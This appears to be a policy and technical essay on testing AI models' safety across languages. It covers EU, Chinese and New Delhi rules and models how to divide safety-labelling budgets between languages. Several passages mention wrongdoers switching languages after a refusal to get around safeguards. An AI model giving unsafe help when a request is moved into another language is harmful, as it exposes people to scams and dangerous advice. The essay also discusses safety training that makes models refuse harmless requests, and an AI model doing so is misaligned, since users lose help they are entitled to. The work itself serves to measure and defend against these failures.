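The law does not specify how a company must consider a language. A company could test 270 prompts in each of 24 languages, or write a paragraph explaining that English safeguards carry over well to other languages. Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which may include testing its algorithms. An independent auditor checks compliance at least once a year and could reasonably ask for evidence that the safeguards carry over.

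Companies must publish their risk assessments within three months of receiving the audit report. The first platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) took on these duties in August 2023 and published their assessments in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI would first publish its assessment in about April 2028.

A company may remove information from the public version of its report if publishing that information would create serious security weaknesses, but it must give the Commission the complete report. OpenAI could therefore give the Commission a breakdown of unsafe answers by language without helping wrongdoers.

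The duty still covers only risks in the EU. It applies if a fraudster uses Hausa to get help with a scam against pensioners in Lyon, but not if ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa to a patient in Kano. European law therefore gives developers more reason to prevent misuse in Hausa that harms people in the EU than to protect most Hausa speakers.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

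Article 55 of the AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks in the EU, but it does not mention languages. Developers can meet some of the Act's other duties with documents, such as a public summary of training data. The Commission's template for this summary has a field for the data's linguistic characteristics, but the summary covers pretraining and safety training together and does not measure safety.

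Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, to have training and test data that suit the geographical and contextual setting in which they are used. A system that marks essays in Maltese would presumably need data in Maltese. A general chatbot usually falls outside this category.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter doesn't specify which languages to test in, but it calls for evaluators to be at least as good at drawing dangerous behaviour out of a model as a realistic wrongdoer would be. A wrongdoer can easily switch languages after a refusal, so an English-only evaluation would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

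The chapter is weaker on harm to speakers. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to consider whether their models pose other risks, but poor advice in Latvian to a suicidal person would not obviously count as one.

Tests based on regulations can miss differences between languages. Ma and colleagues tested models' safety in 18 languages and also scored their compliance with three sets of rules and principles, including the AI Act. GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on compliance and 77.5% on multilingual safety, while Qwen3-VL scored 77.1% and 64.0%. The two tests use different questions, so the differences in scores don't measure a safety gap, but a good compliance score evidently doesn't guarantee good results across languages.

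### Chinese thresholds and the New Delhi commitments

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Many of the questions to refuse concern political content that the government forbids, so a high score is not the same as safety in the sense used here. But setting both limits would work for other harms too.

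The document requires several sources of training data for each language, but its tests don't set a separate target for each language. If 5% of the questions a service should refuse were in Uyghur, the service could answer all of them and still pass if it refused the rest. A regulator that wants to protect speakers of a particular language has to set a threshold for that language.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, agreeing to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations. They also agreed to share evidence on how people use AI, to support policy on jobs and skills (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed, as did the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI (TelecomLive's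 *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*). TelecomLive doesn't list xAI or any Chinese company among the signatories.

Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and that companies can choose their own tools and evaluation methods. The commitments also concern performance in general, so a company could arguably keep its promise without testing safety. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published seven months after the summit, Anthropic reported a knowledge test in ten Indian languages, but Hindi was still the only Indian language in its standard safety test.

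Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the promise but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want outsiders to evaluate the models, and they want companies to publish detailed results regularly. They also warn that translating an English health test into an Indian language may leave out the questions people in India ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common there than in most Western countries. They cite Samiksha as a better example. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built this evaluation suite with India's community health workers, and it reflects the terms people use and the answer length they prefer.

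### Enforcement

The Commission has questioned a company about its language coverage at least once. In May 2024 it asked X for details and internal documents after X cut its moderation team by almost 20% and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven, as EUbusiness reported in *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*. The Commission noticed the cut by comparing two of X's own reports, so the duty to report helped it find a possible problem.

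However, a question from the Commission does not necessarily lead to a penalty. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. None of these breaches concerned languages. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X handled the risks from Grok. The case could clarify what a company has to do before it adds a chatbot to a platform, even if it does not address languages.

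Regulators also depend on companies for accurate data. The Commission introduced standard templates for transparency reports in July 2025, and the first reports to use them covered the second half of that year. Trujillo and colleagues examined the reports from the eight largest social media platforms and found faults in all of them. They also examined the records of individual moderation decisions, which platforms must submit without undue delay. X submitted almost none for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the six months was about 31 days. If companies make such mistakes when counting their own decisions, a regulator should check some of the underlying answers before relying on their error rates in Latvian.

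Outside researchers could do some of that checking. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect it to apply to OpenAI as well. Researchers at a university in Riga could then test OpenAI's safeguards in Latvian and compare the results with the company's account of them.

### Whether language duties delay releases

Developers now release new models within weeks of each other, so a long test before every release would be a heavy burden. Most of the delay comes from recruiting and training people for the first time, which took 12 weeks in the Hausa example. After that, one person can grade 270 answers in about 11 hours, at 2.5 minutes each. If a regulator wanted the same precision in each of 16 policy areas, grading would take 180 hours per language, or a week for five people. Having three people grade each answer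 would triple the staff or the time needed. Teams for different languages can work at the same time, so testing 24 languages need not take longer than testing one. Staffing would be harder for Maltese, for which Meta reported only one reviewer.

A testing duty would not yet be practical for many languages. *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, from the United Nations' development agency (UNDP), reports that most low-resource languages still can't be systematically tested for safety because models don't handle them well enough for the prompts to work. A law that required a full safety test in every language at once would therefore produce many meaningless scores. UNDP recommends first testing whether a model recognises the script and understands the text, and moving on to harder tests later.

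Companies sometimes hold products back because of regulation. Meta, for example, delayed its AI assistant in the EU until March 2025 after a dispute over privacy. A company might well drop a small language if the law made supporting it expensive, though the Meta case doesn't show that requiring tests in more languages would have this effect. A company is most likely to drop a language if the testing requirement covers only the languages it says it supports, because it can then avoid the requirement by shortening its list. Meta already treats use of Llama 4 outside 12 languages as the deployer's responsibility. A requirement based on where a company offers its service is harder to avoid, because the company would have to stop offering the service in Latvia to get out of testing in Latvian.

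A regulator could also let developers run some tests after release. If OpenAI found a month after launch that ChatGPT gave bad medical advice in Latvian, it could correct the model for everyone, though people would have been at risk in the meantime. Tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks should come before release, because a single failure may do great damage. Models with open weights need both kinds of test before release, since the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

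## How to divide a budget between languages

A developer has to decide how many safety labels to buy in each language it covers, whether it covers that language for fairness, legal reasons or revenue. Each extra label in a language does a little less good than the one before, so the developer has to work out when the next dollar would do more good in another language.

### The rule for the least total harm

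Suppose that the rate of unsafe answers in a language falls with the number of labels n according to

u = a × n^(−b).

(Here n counts labels, not speakers.) The constant a sets the starting risk, and b determines how quickly the rate falls. At b = 0.5, halving the rate takes four times as many labels. Each language also has a unit cost c and a weight w, which depends on the developer's view of fairness. If w is the number of users and each user asks one risky question a year, the expected number of unsafe answers is

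H = w₁a₁n₁^(−b) + w₂a₂n₂^(−b) + …

The developer wants to make H as small as possible with a fixed budget B:

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … = B.

By differentiation, one more label in a language prevents about b × w × a × n^(−b−1) unsafe answers. A label costs c, so the last dollar spent there prevents

b × w × a / (c × n^(1+b)).

If this number were higher in one language than in another, the developer could reduce H by moving a dollar to the first. At the best division it must therefore have the same value, λ, in every language. Setting the expression equal to λ and solving for n gives

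n = (b × w × a / (λ × c))^(1/(1+b)).

Since b and λ are the same everywhere, n is proportional to

(w × a / c)^(1/(1+b)),

and the budget fixes the scale. The exponent is less than 1, so the number of labels grows more slowly than the weight. At b = 0.5 the exponent is two thirds. A language with a 64th of the users then gets a 16th as many labels, if risk and cost are the same.

A language with more expensive labels gets fewer of them but more money. At b = 0.5, a language whose labels cost twice as much gets 37% fewer labels and 26% more money.

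### The rule for the lowest worst rate

A developer worried about misuse may prefer to minimise the highest unsafe rate in any language. If one language is safer than the worst, the developer can move money from it to the worst one, and it can keep doing so until the rates are equal. Every language then has the same rate u, so a × n^(−b) = u and

n = (a / u)^(1/b).

The weights have dropped out, so the number of users no longer matters. Costs affect only how low the common rate can go:

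u = [(c₁a₁^(1/b) + c₂a₂^(1/b) + …) / B]^b.

At b = 0.5, a language with twice the starting risk gets four times as many labels.

### Three invented languages

Suppose that b is 0.5, the budget is $53,000 and the developer covers three languages, which the table calls Large, Medium and Small.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (millions) | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| Starting risk a | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
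| Unsafe rate after 100 labels | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Cost of a label | $2 | $4 | $5 |

With users in millions, w × a / c is 12.8 for Large, 1.6 for Medium and 0.2 for Small, a ratio of 64 to 8 to 1. Raising each term of the ratio to the power of two thirds gives 16 to 4 to 1. Sixteen labels in Large, four in Medium and one in Small cost $53 together, so the budget covers a thousand such sets. The next table compares this division with four others, listing Large, Medium and Small in that order.

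| Division | Labels | Unsafe rates | Unsafe answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 16,000 / 4,000 / 1,000 | 0.32% / 1.26% / 3.16% | 335,000 |
| In proportion to users | 20,558 / 2,570 / 321 | 0.28% / 1.58% / 5.58% | 361,000 |
| Equal numbers of labels | 4,818 each | 0.58% / 1.15% / 1.44% | 475,000 |
| Lowest worst rate | 1,076 / 4,305 / 6,726 | 1.22% in all three | 890,000 |
| Least total harm, no rate above 2% | 13,500 / 3,375 / 2,500 | 0.34% / 1.38% / 2.00% | 350,000 |

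Small gets four times as many labels per user as Large under the first rule, yet its speakers still face ten times the risk. The worst-case rule removes that difference, but it allows 578,000 more unsafe answers a year in Large while preventing about 19,000 in Small.

The last row is a compromise. The developer first buys enough labels to bring Small's rate down to 2%, then divides the remaining money according to the first rule. The highest rate falls by more than a third, while the total number of unsafe answers rises by only 5%. A developer that cares about both the highest rate and the total would do better with a cap like this than with either pure rule.

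### Transfer between languages

The calculation so far assumes that a label in one language does nothing for the others. If it counts as a fraction t of a label elsewhere, each language has an effective number of labels

m = n + t × (labels in all other languages),

and m replaces n in the formula for the unsafe rate. There is no longer a simple expression for the best division, but a computer can find it easily.

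At t = 10%, total harm is lowest with about 21,500 labels in Large, 2,500 in Medium and none in Small. Small's unsafe rate still falls from 3.2% to 2.0%, because the labels in the other languages reduce it as much as 2,400 labels in Small would. Small stops getting labels once t passes roughly 5%.

Under the worst-case rule, transfer has the opposite effect. At t = 10%, Small gets about 7,200 labels and Large only 85, because training in the other two languages now carries over to Large. All three rates fall to 1.14%.

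Transfer in real models is uneven. Suppose it stays at 10% between Large and Medium, but nothing carries over to or from Small. The rule that minimizes total harm then gives Small about 1,050 labels, slightly more than it got with no transfer between any of the languages. A small language's need for its own labels can therefore depend more on whether safety carries over to it than on how many people speak it.

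### The cost of opening a language

Each new language has a fixed cost, so the developer has to choose which languages to include before dividing the remaining money among them. With three languages it can try every combination, but with 100 there are more than 10³⁰ combinations, so it would have to add languages one at a time and stop when the next one is no longer worth its cost.

Suppose the developer has a budget of $53,000 and already has raters for Large, and transfer is 10% between all three languages. Opening Medium then reduces total harm only if it costs less than about $4,500, or 8.6% of the budget. If it costs more, the developer does better to spend the whole budget on Large. If opening Medium cost $30,000, the amount assumed earlier for Hausa, it would be worth doing only with a budget above roughly $350,000.

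The answer for Small again depends on transfer. Without transfer, the formula gives an infinite unsafe rate at zero labels, so we assume a rate of 10% there instead. Opening Small is then worth up to about $14,600, more than three times the limit for Medium, although Small has an eighth as many users. The limit for Medium is lower because Medium already gets a good deal of protection from labels in Large.

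### What experiments on language tasks found

Researchers have tested ways to divide data between languages for tasks such as finding names in a text or answering questions about it. These experiments show how much the exact division matters, though they did not test safety training.

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, solved almost the same equation for pretraining text. They trained more than 100 models on 23 languages from five families and found that a model's prediction error on a family falls as a power of that family's share of the text. The share of one family hardly affected the error in another, but text in one language improved predictions in others of the same family. Compared with equal shares, the best mix reduced the total error by only 0.3% in a small model and 0.7% in one 14 times as large, with each family's error measured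 relative to a model trained on that family alone. The researchers calculated the mix from the small model, so a developer might be able to fit its own curves with little compute. Safety training may not scale as predictably, since English-only training worked well for a small model in the RefusEU experiment but badly for a larger one.

Khanuja and colleagues tried a greedy method, which hands out labels one at a time. They first trained two models on each of seven languages of India, including English, and fitted a curve for its effect on each of ten languages. Each label then goes to the language where the curves predict the largest gain. The gain is the rise in the speaker-weighted score M plus the fall in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. If k languages have scores y₁ to y_k, from lowest to highest, the Gini coefficient is

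G = [k + 1 − 2 × (k × y₁ + (k − 1) × y₂ + … + y_k) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_k)] / k.

It is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single language has everything.

In safety work, the Gini coefficient can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from harmless or unsafe response rates. In the earlier example of Hindi, Odia and Bodo, it is 0.07 for the harmless rates but 0.44 for the unsafe rates. A developer that used the harmless rates would conclude that the languages are nearly equal, even though their speakers face very different risks.

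The greedy method barely beat an equal split. Khanuja and colleagues write that it gave a higher M in five of six cases and a lower Gini in all of them. But in their results, its M is higher in three cases, equal in one and lower in two, never by more than half a point, and its Gini is the same every time. The Gini could change little because the researchers calculate it over 23 languages, and the 13 without test data for this task appear to count as zero, which alone produces a Gini of 0.57.

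The method also chose nearly equal shares, from 1,302 to 1,557 labels per language in one model with a budget of 10,000. One likely reason is that it predicts the effect of each language's labels as if the model had trained on that language alone, so it doesn't allow for the possibility that labels in Hindi have already taught the model much of what labels in Marathi would. Both ways of spreading the labels did far better than English alone. With 1,000 labels, the greedy method scored 65.3 and 73.6 in the two models, while English alone scored 59.0 and 70.5 with 10,000.

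*Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems* (Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues, 2021) tested different ways to divide about 4,500 labels. The model had already trained on English questions and machine translations of them. The table shows average scores across seven languages other than English.

| Use of the labels | Average score | Gap between best and worst language |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 72.3 | 17.1 |
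| Three languages | 74.5 | 18.6 |
| Eight languages, 500 each | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| 4,500 in every language, a much larger budget | 79.9 | 8.3 |

Returns diminish quickly. In the last row, nine times as many labels per language added just 1.2 points. Debnath and colleagues also reconsidered an existing dataset of about 87,000 examples in nine languages. With 500 training examples per language, the same labeling effort could have covered 19 languages and raised the expected average across them from 74 to 78. But they assumed another 4,000 examples per language for development and testing, so nearly 90% of the labels would not have been used for training.

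A developer may also have no labels in the language it wants to serve. Idris, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Budget-Xfer*, trained models on labels from other African languages and tested them in Hausa, Yorùbá and Swahili. In 288 runs, spreading the budget over five source languages gave an average score of 0.572, compared with 0.472 for the single most similar language. However, the single language often ran out of data, so that strategy used only 57% of its budget on average, which weakens the evidence for spreading. For sentiment in Swahili, where Hausa had enough data, the single source scored higher. The choice of five languages made no significant difference, and raising the budget for finding names from 10,000 to 15,000 sentences did not improve results.

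Together these studies support spreading labels over several languages without worrying much about the exact shares. They don't show that equal shares are always close to the best. In the invented example, dividing the labels equally led to 42% more harm than the best division, because one language had 64 times as many users as another and training in one didn't carry over to the other.

### The closest safety experiments

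There seems to be no published safety experiment that divides a fixed number of labels between languages in several ways and compares the results. Krasnodębska and colleagues kept the amount of data constant but used it all for one language at a time.

*How I Aligned Your Model* offers evidence on transfer. Its researchers tested their models in 43 languages, besides English, that were used in the safety training and in 16 that were not. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average unsafe rate fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the others, so transfer looks almost complete. But some languages were exceptions. In Apertus 8B, the rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, neither of which was in the training data. In Olmo, it rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, which was in the training data, possibly because the model had previously understood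 too little Amharic to give useful answers, even to harmful requests. A developer that divided its budget using the average transfer rate would spend nothing on Zulu, where Apertus most needed more safety training.

### Curves that nobody knows in advance

Starting risk in a language depends on more than the amount of text available in it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested a small Llama model on 313 harmful prompts per language and counted 6 unsafe answers in English, 31 in Vietnamese, 149 in Japanese and 179 in Bengali, even though Japanese has far more text on the web than Vietnamese. The paper's method for editing the model reduced the count in most languages but raised it in Hebrew from 109 to 115, which a curve that always falls would not predict.

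The shape of the curve also depends on the training method. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), 100 harmful examples were enough to teach a model safe answers when the training loss also penalised words with similar meanings, but too few with another loss. A developer that changes its method therefore has to measure its curves again.

The rule for the least total harm is robust to errors. If the developer in the example underestimated Small's starting risk by half, it would buy about 650 labels for Small instead of 1,000. Total harm would rise by less than 1%, though Small's unsafe rate would rise from 3.2% to 3.9%. Under the worst-case rule, the same mistake would raise the highest unsafe rate by 45%.

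Some unsafe answers may remain however many labels the developer buys. Adding a constant floor to the formula for u doesn't change the first rule, because differentiating removes the constant. But it can ruin the second, worst-case rule. If one language has a floor of 3% and the others can reach 1%, a developer following that rule will spend heavily on the language with the 3% floor, even though it can never match the others.

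The formula also counts only unsafe answers. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that more safety examples reduced harmful answers, but that too many made the model refuse harmless requests. The loss of helpfulness from safety training also differs between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with versions that had lost their ability to refuse. It gave them harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and counted how often a model judge found the answer from the version that couldn't refuse more helpful. In most cases, this happened more often outside English. In most of the models, Chinese speakers lost more helpfulness than English speakers, even where safety training had protected both about equally. Refusals explained only part of the loss, because the safety-trained models also gave less detailed and less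 practical answers. Qwen3 appeared to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had barely taken effect there.

A developer can account for lost helpfulness by minimising the sum of w × (u + r × v), where v is the rate of such losses and r is how bad each one is compared with an unsafe answer. Extra labels are then worthwhile only if they reduce u by more than they increase r × v.

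### Harms that differ by place and opponents who adapt

The formula treats all unsafe answers as equally bad. A developer can correct for this by giving each policy area in each language its own curve and multiplying the weight by the average damage, h, of an unsafe answer. At b = 0.5, an area where unsafe answers do eight times as much damage gets four times as many labels. But h is hard to estimate. Bad advice about a sick child may do more damage in a village without a doctor than in a city, and a developer has little data on how much more.

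Because a fraudster can switch languages, past misuse in Small says little about future misuse. The worst-case rule allows for this, but only among the languages it covers. For N languages with the same a and c, the common rate is

u = a × (c × N / B)^b.

If b = 0.5 and nothing transfers between languages, spreading a budget evenly over 100 languages makes the rate in each ten times as high as spending the whole budget on that language would. Buying labels separately for each language is therefore an expensive defence against someone who can use any language. A developer would probably do better to pay first for a shared defence, such as translating messages and running an English classifier on them, and then divide the rest of the budget between languages according to the harm to their speakers.

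### Tests too small to show the gap

All these calculations need unsafe rates, which small tests measure imprecisely. A developer would need about 2,750 prompts per measurement to distinguish the 3.2% unsafe rate in Small from the 2.0% that transfer would produce. Checking the answers from both measurements, at the $1.82 per answer assumed for Hausa, would cost about $10,000, twice what the first rule spends on Small's labels.

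Adding more prompts doesn't correct for a biased judge. *How I Aligned Your Model* had three model judges grade a sample of the same answers. Its main judge rated Apertus 4.1 percentage points less safe on translated prompts than on English ones, and a second judge agreed, but a third rated it 1.6 points safer. A developer using the third judge might have concluded that the money should go to English.

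Safety rates also change after the developer has measured them. Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless training shifted safety in ways unrelated to changes in general ability. So a stable exam score after a model update doesn't show that the safety rates still hold.

### Testing first and spending later

A developer can start without knowing the curves. It can test a little in many languages, spend part of the budget where the results are worst, and test again before spending more.

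The first round can be small because it only has to find large gaps. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 60 varied harmful prompts, its true rate of unsafe answers is probably below 5%. Given 60 prompts in each language, the small Llama model would have produced about 34 unsafe answers in Bengali, 6 in Vietnamese and 1 in English. Those results would show that Bengali needs work, but they wouldn't reliably rank Vietnamese and English. One person can grade 60 answers in two and a half hours. Grading 100 languages would cost about $11,000 at the Hausa rate, plus the cost of finding a trustworthy speaker of each. Fully opening all 100 at $30,000 each would cost $3 million.

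The second round measures the curves in a few of the languages that did badly. Suppose that the unsafe rate in Medium is 8% after 100 labels and 4% after 400. Then

b = log(8% / 4%) / log(400 / 100) = 0.5,

and a = 0.08 × √100 = 0.8. The developer needs about 550 test prompts at each step to be reasonably sure of seeing such a difference, so it can't do this everywhere. It could use the same b for related languages, as a first guess.

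The developer can use the same tests to measure transfer by also running them in languages it hasn't trained in. Suppose it buys 4,000 labels in Medium and none in Small, where a is 1.0, and the rate in Small is then 5%. By the formula, 400 labels in Small would produce the same rate, so t is 400/4,000, or 10%.

From then on, the developer can buy labels in batches. Because a × n^(−b) is just the current unsafe rate u, the number of unsafe answers that the next dollar prevents is

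b × w × u / (c × n).

After 500 labels in each of the three invented languages, and without transfer, this is about 572 a year in Large, 72 in Medium and 9 in Small. The next batches go to Large until it has 2,000 labels, when Medium becomes equally good value. Small starts getting batches when Large has 8,000 labels and Medium has 2,000. If the budget lasts, the developer reaches the same division as the original formula, but can correct its estimates along the way.

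After an initial batch, Moniz and colleagues repeatedly bought labels for the examples about which the model was least certain. When the task was finding names, this method first selected more English examples and then shifted to Spanish and German, where the model was doing worse. The average score rose from 79.1 to 80.5. Relying on uncertainty is riskier for safety training, because a model can give dangerous advice in Hausa with complete confidence. A developer should therefore base later spending on answers that people have checked.

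A developer should use new prompts in every round of testing. In a small test, the worst results are partly due to bad luck, so the rates for those languages will tend to look better next time even if the training did nothing. Likewise, some languages will pass the first round by luck, so the developer should keep part of its testing budget to retest those that passed.
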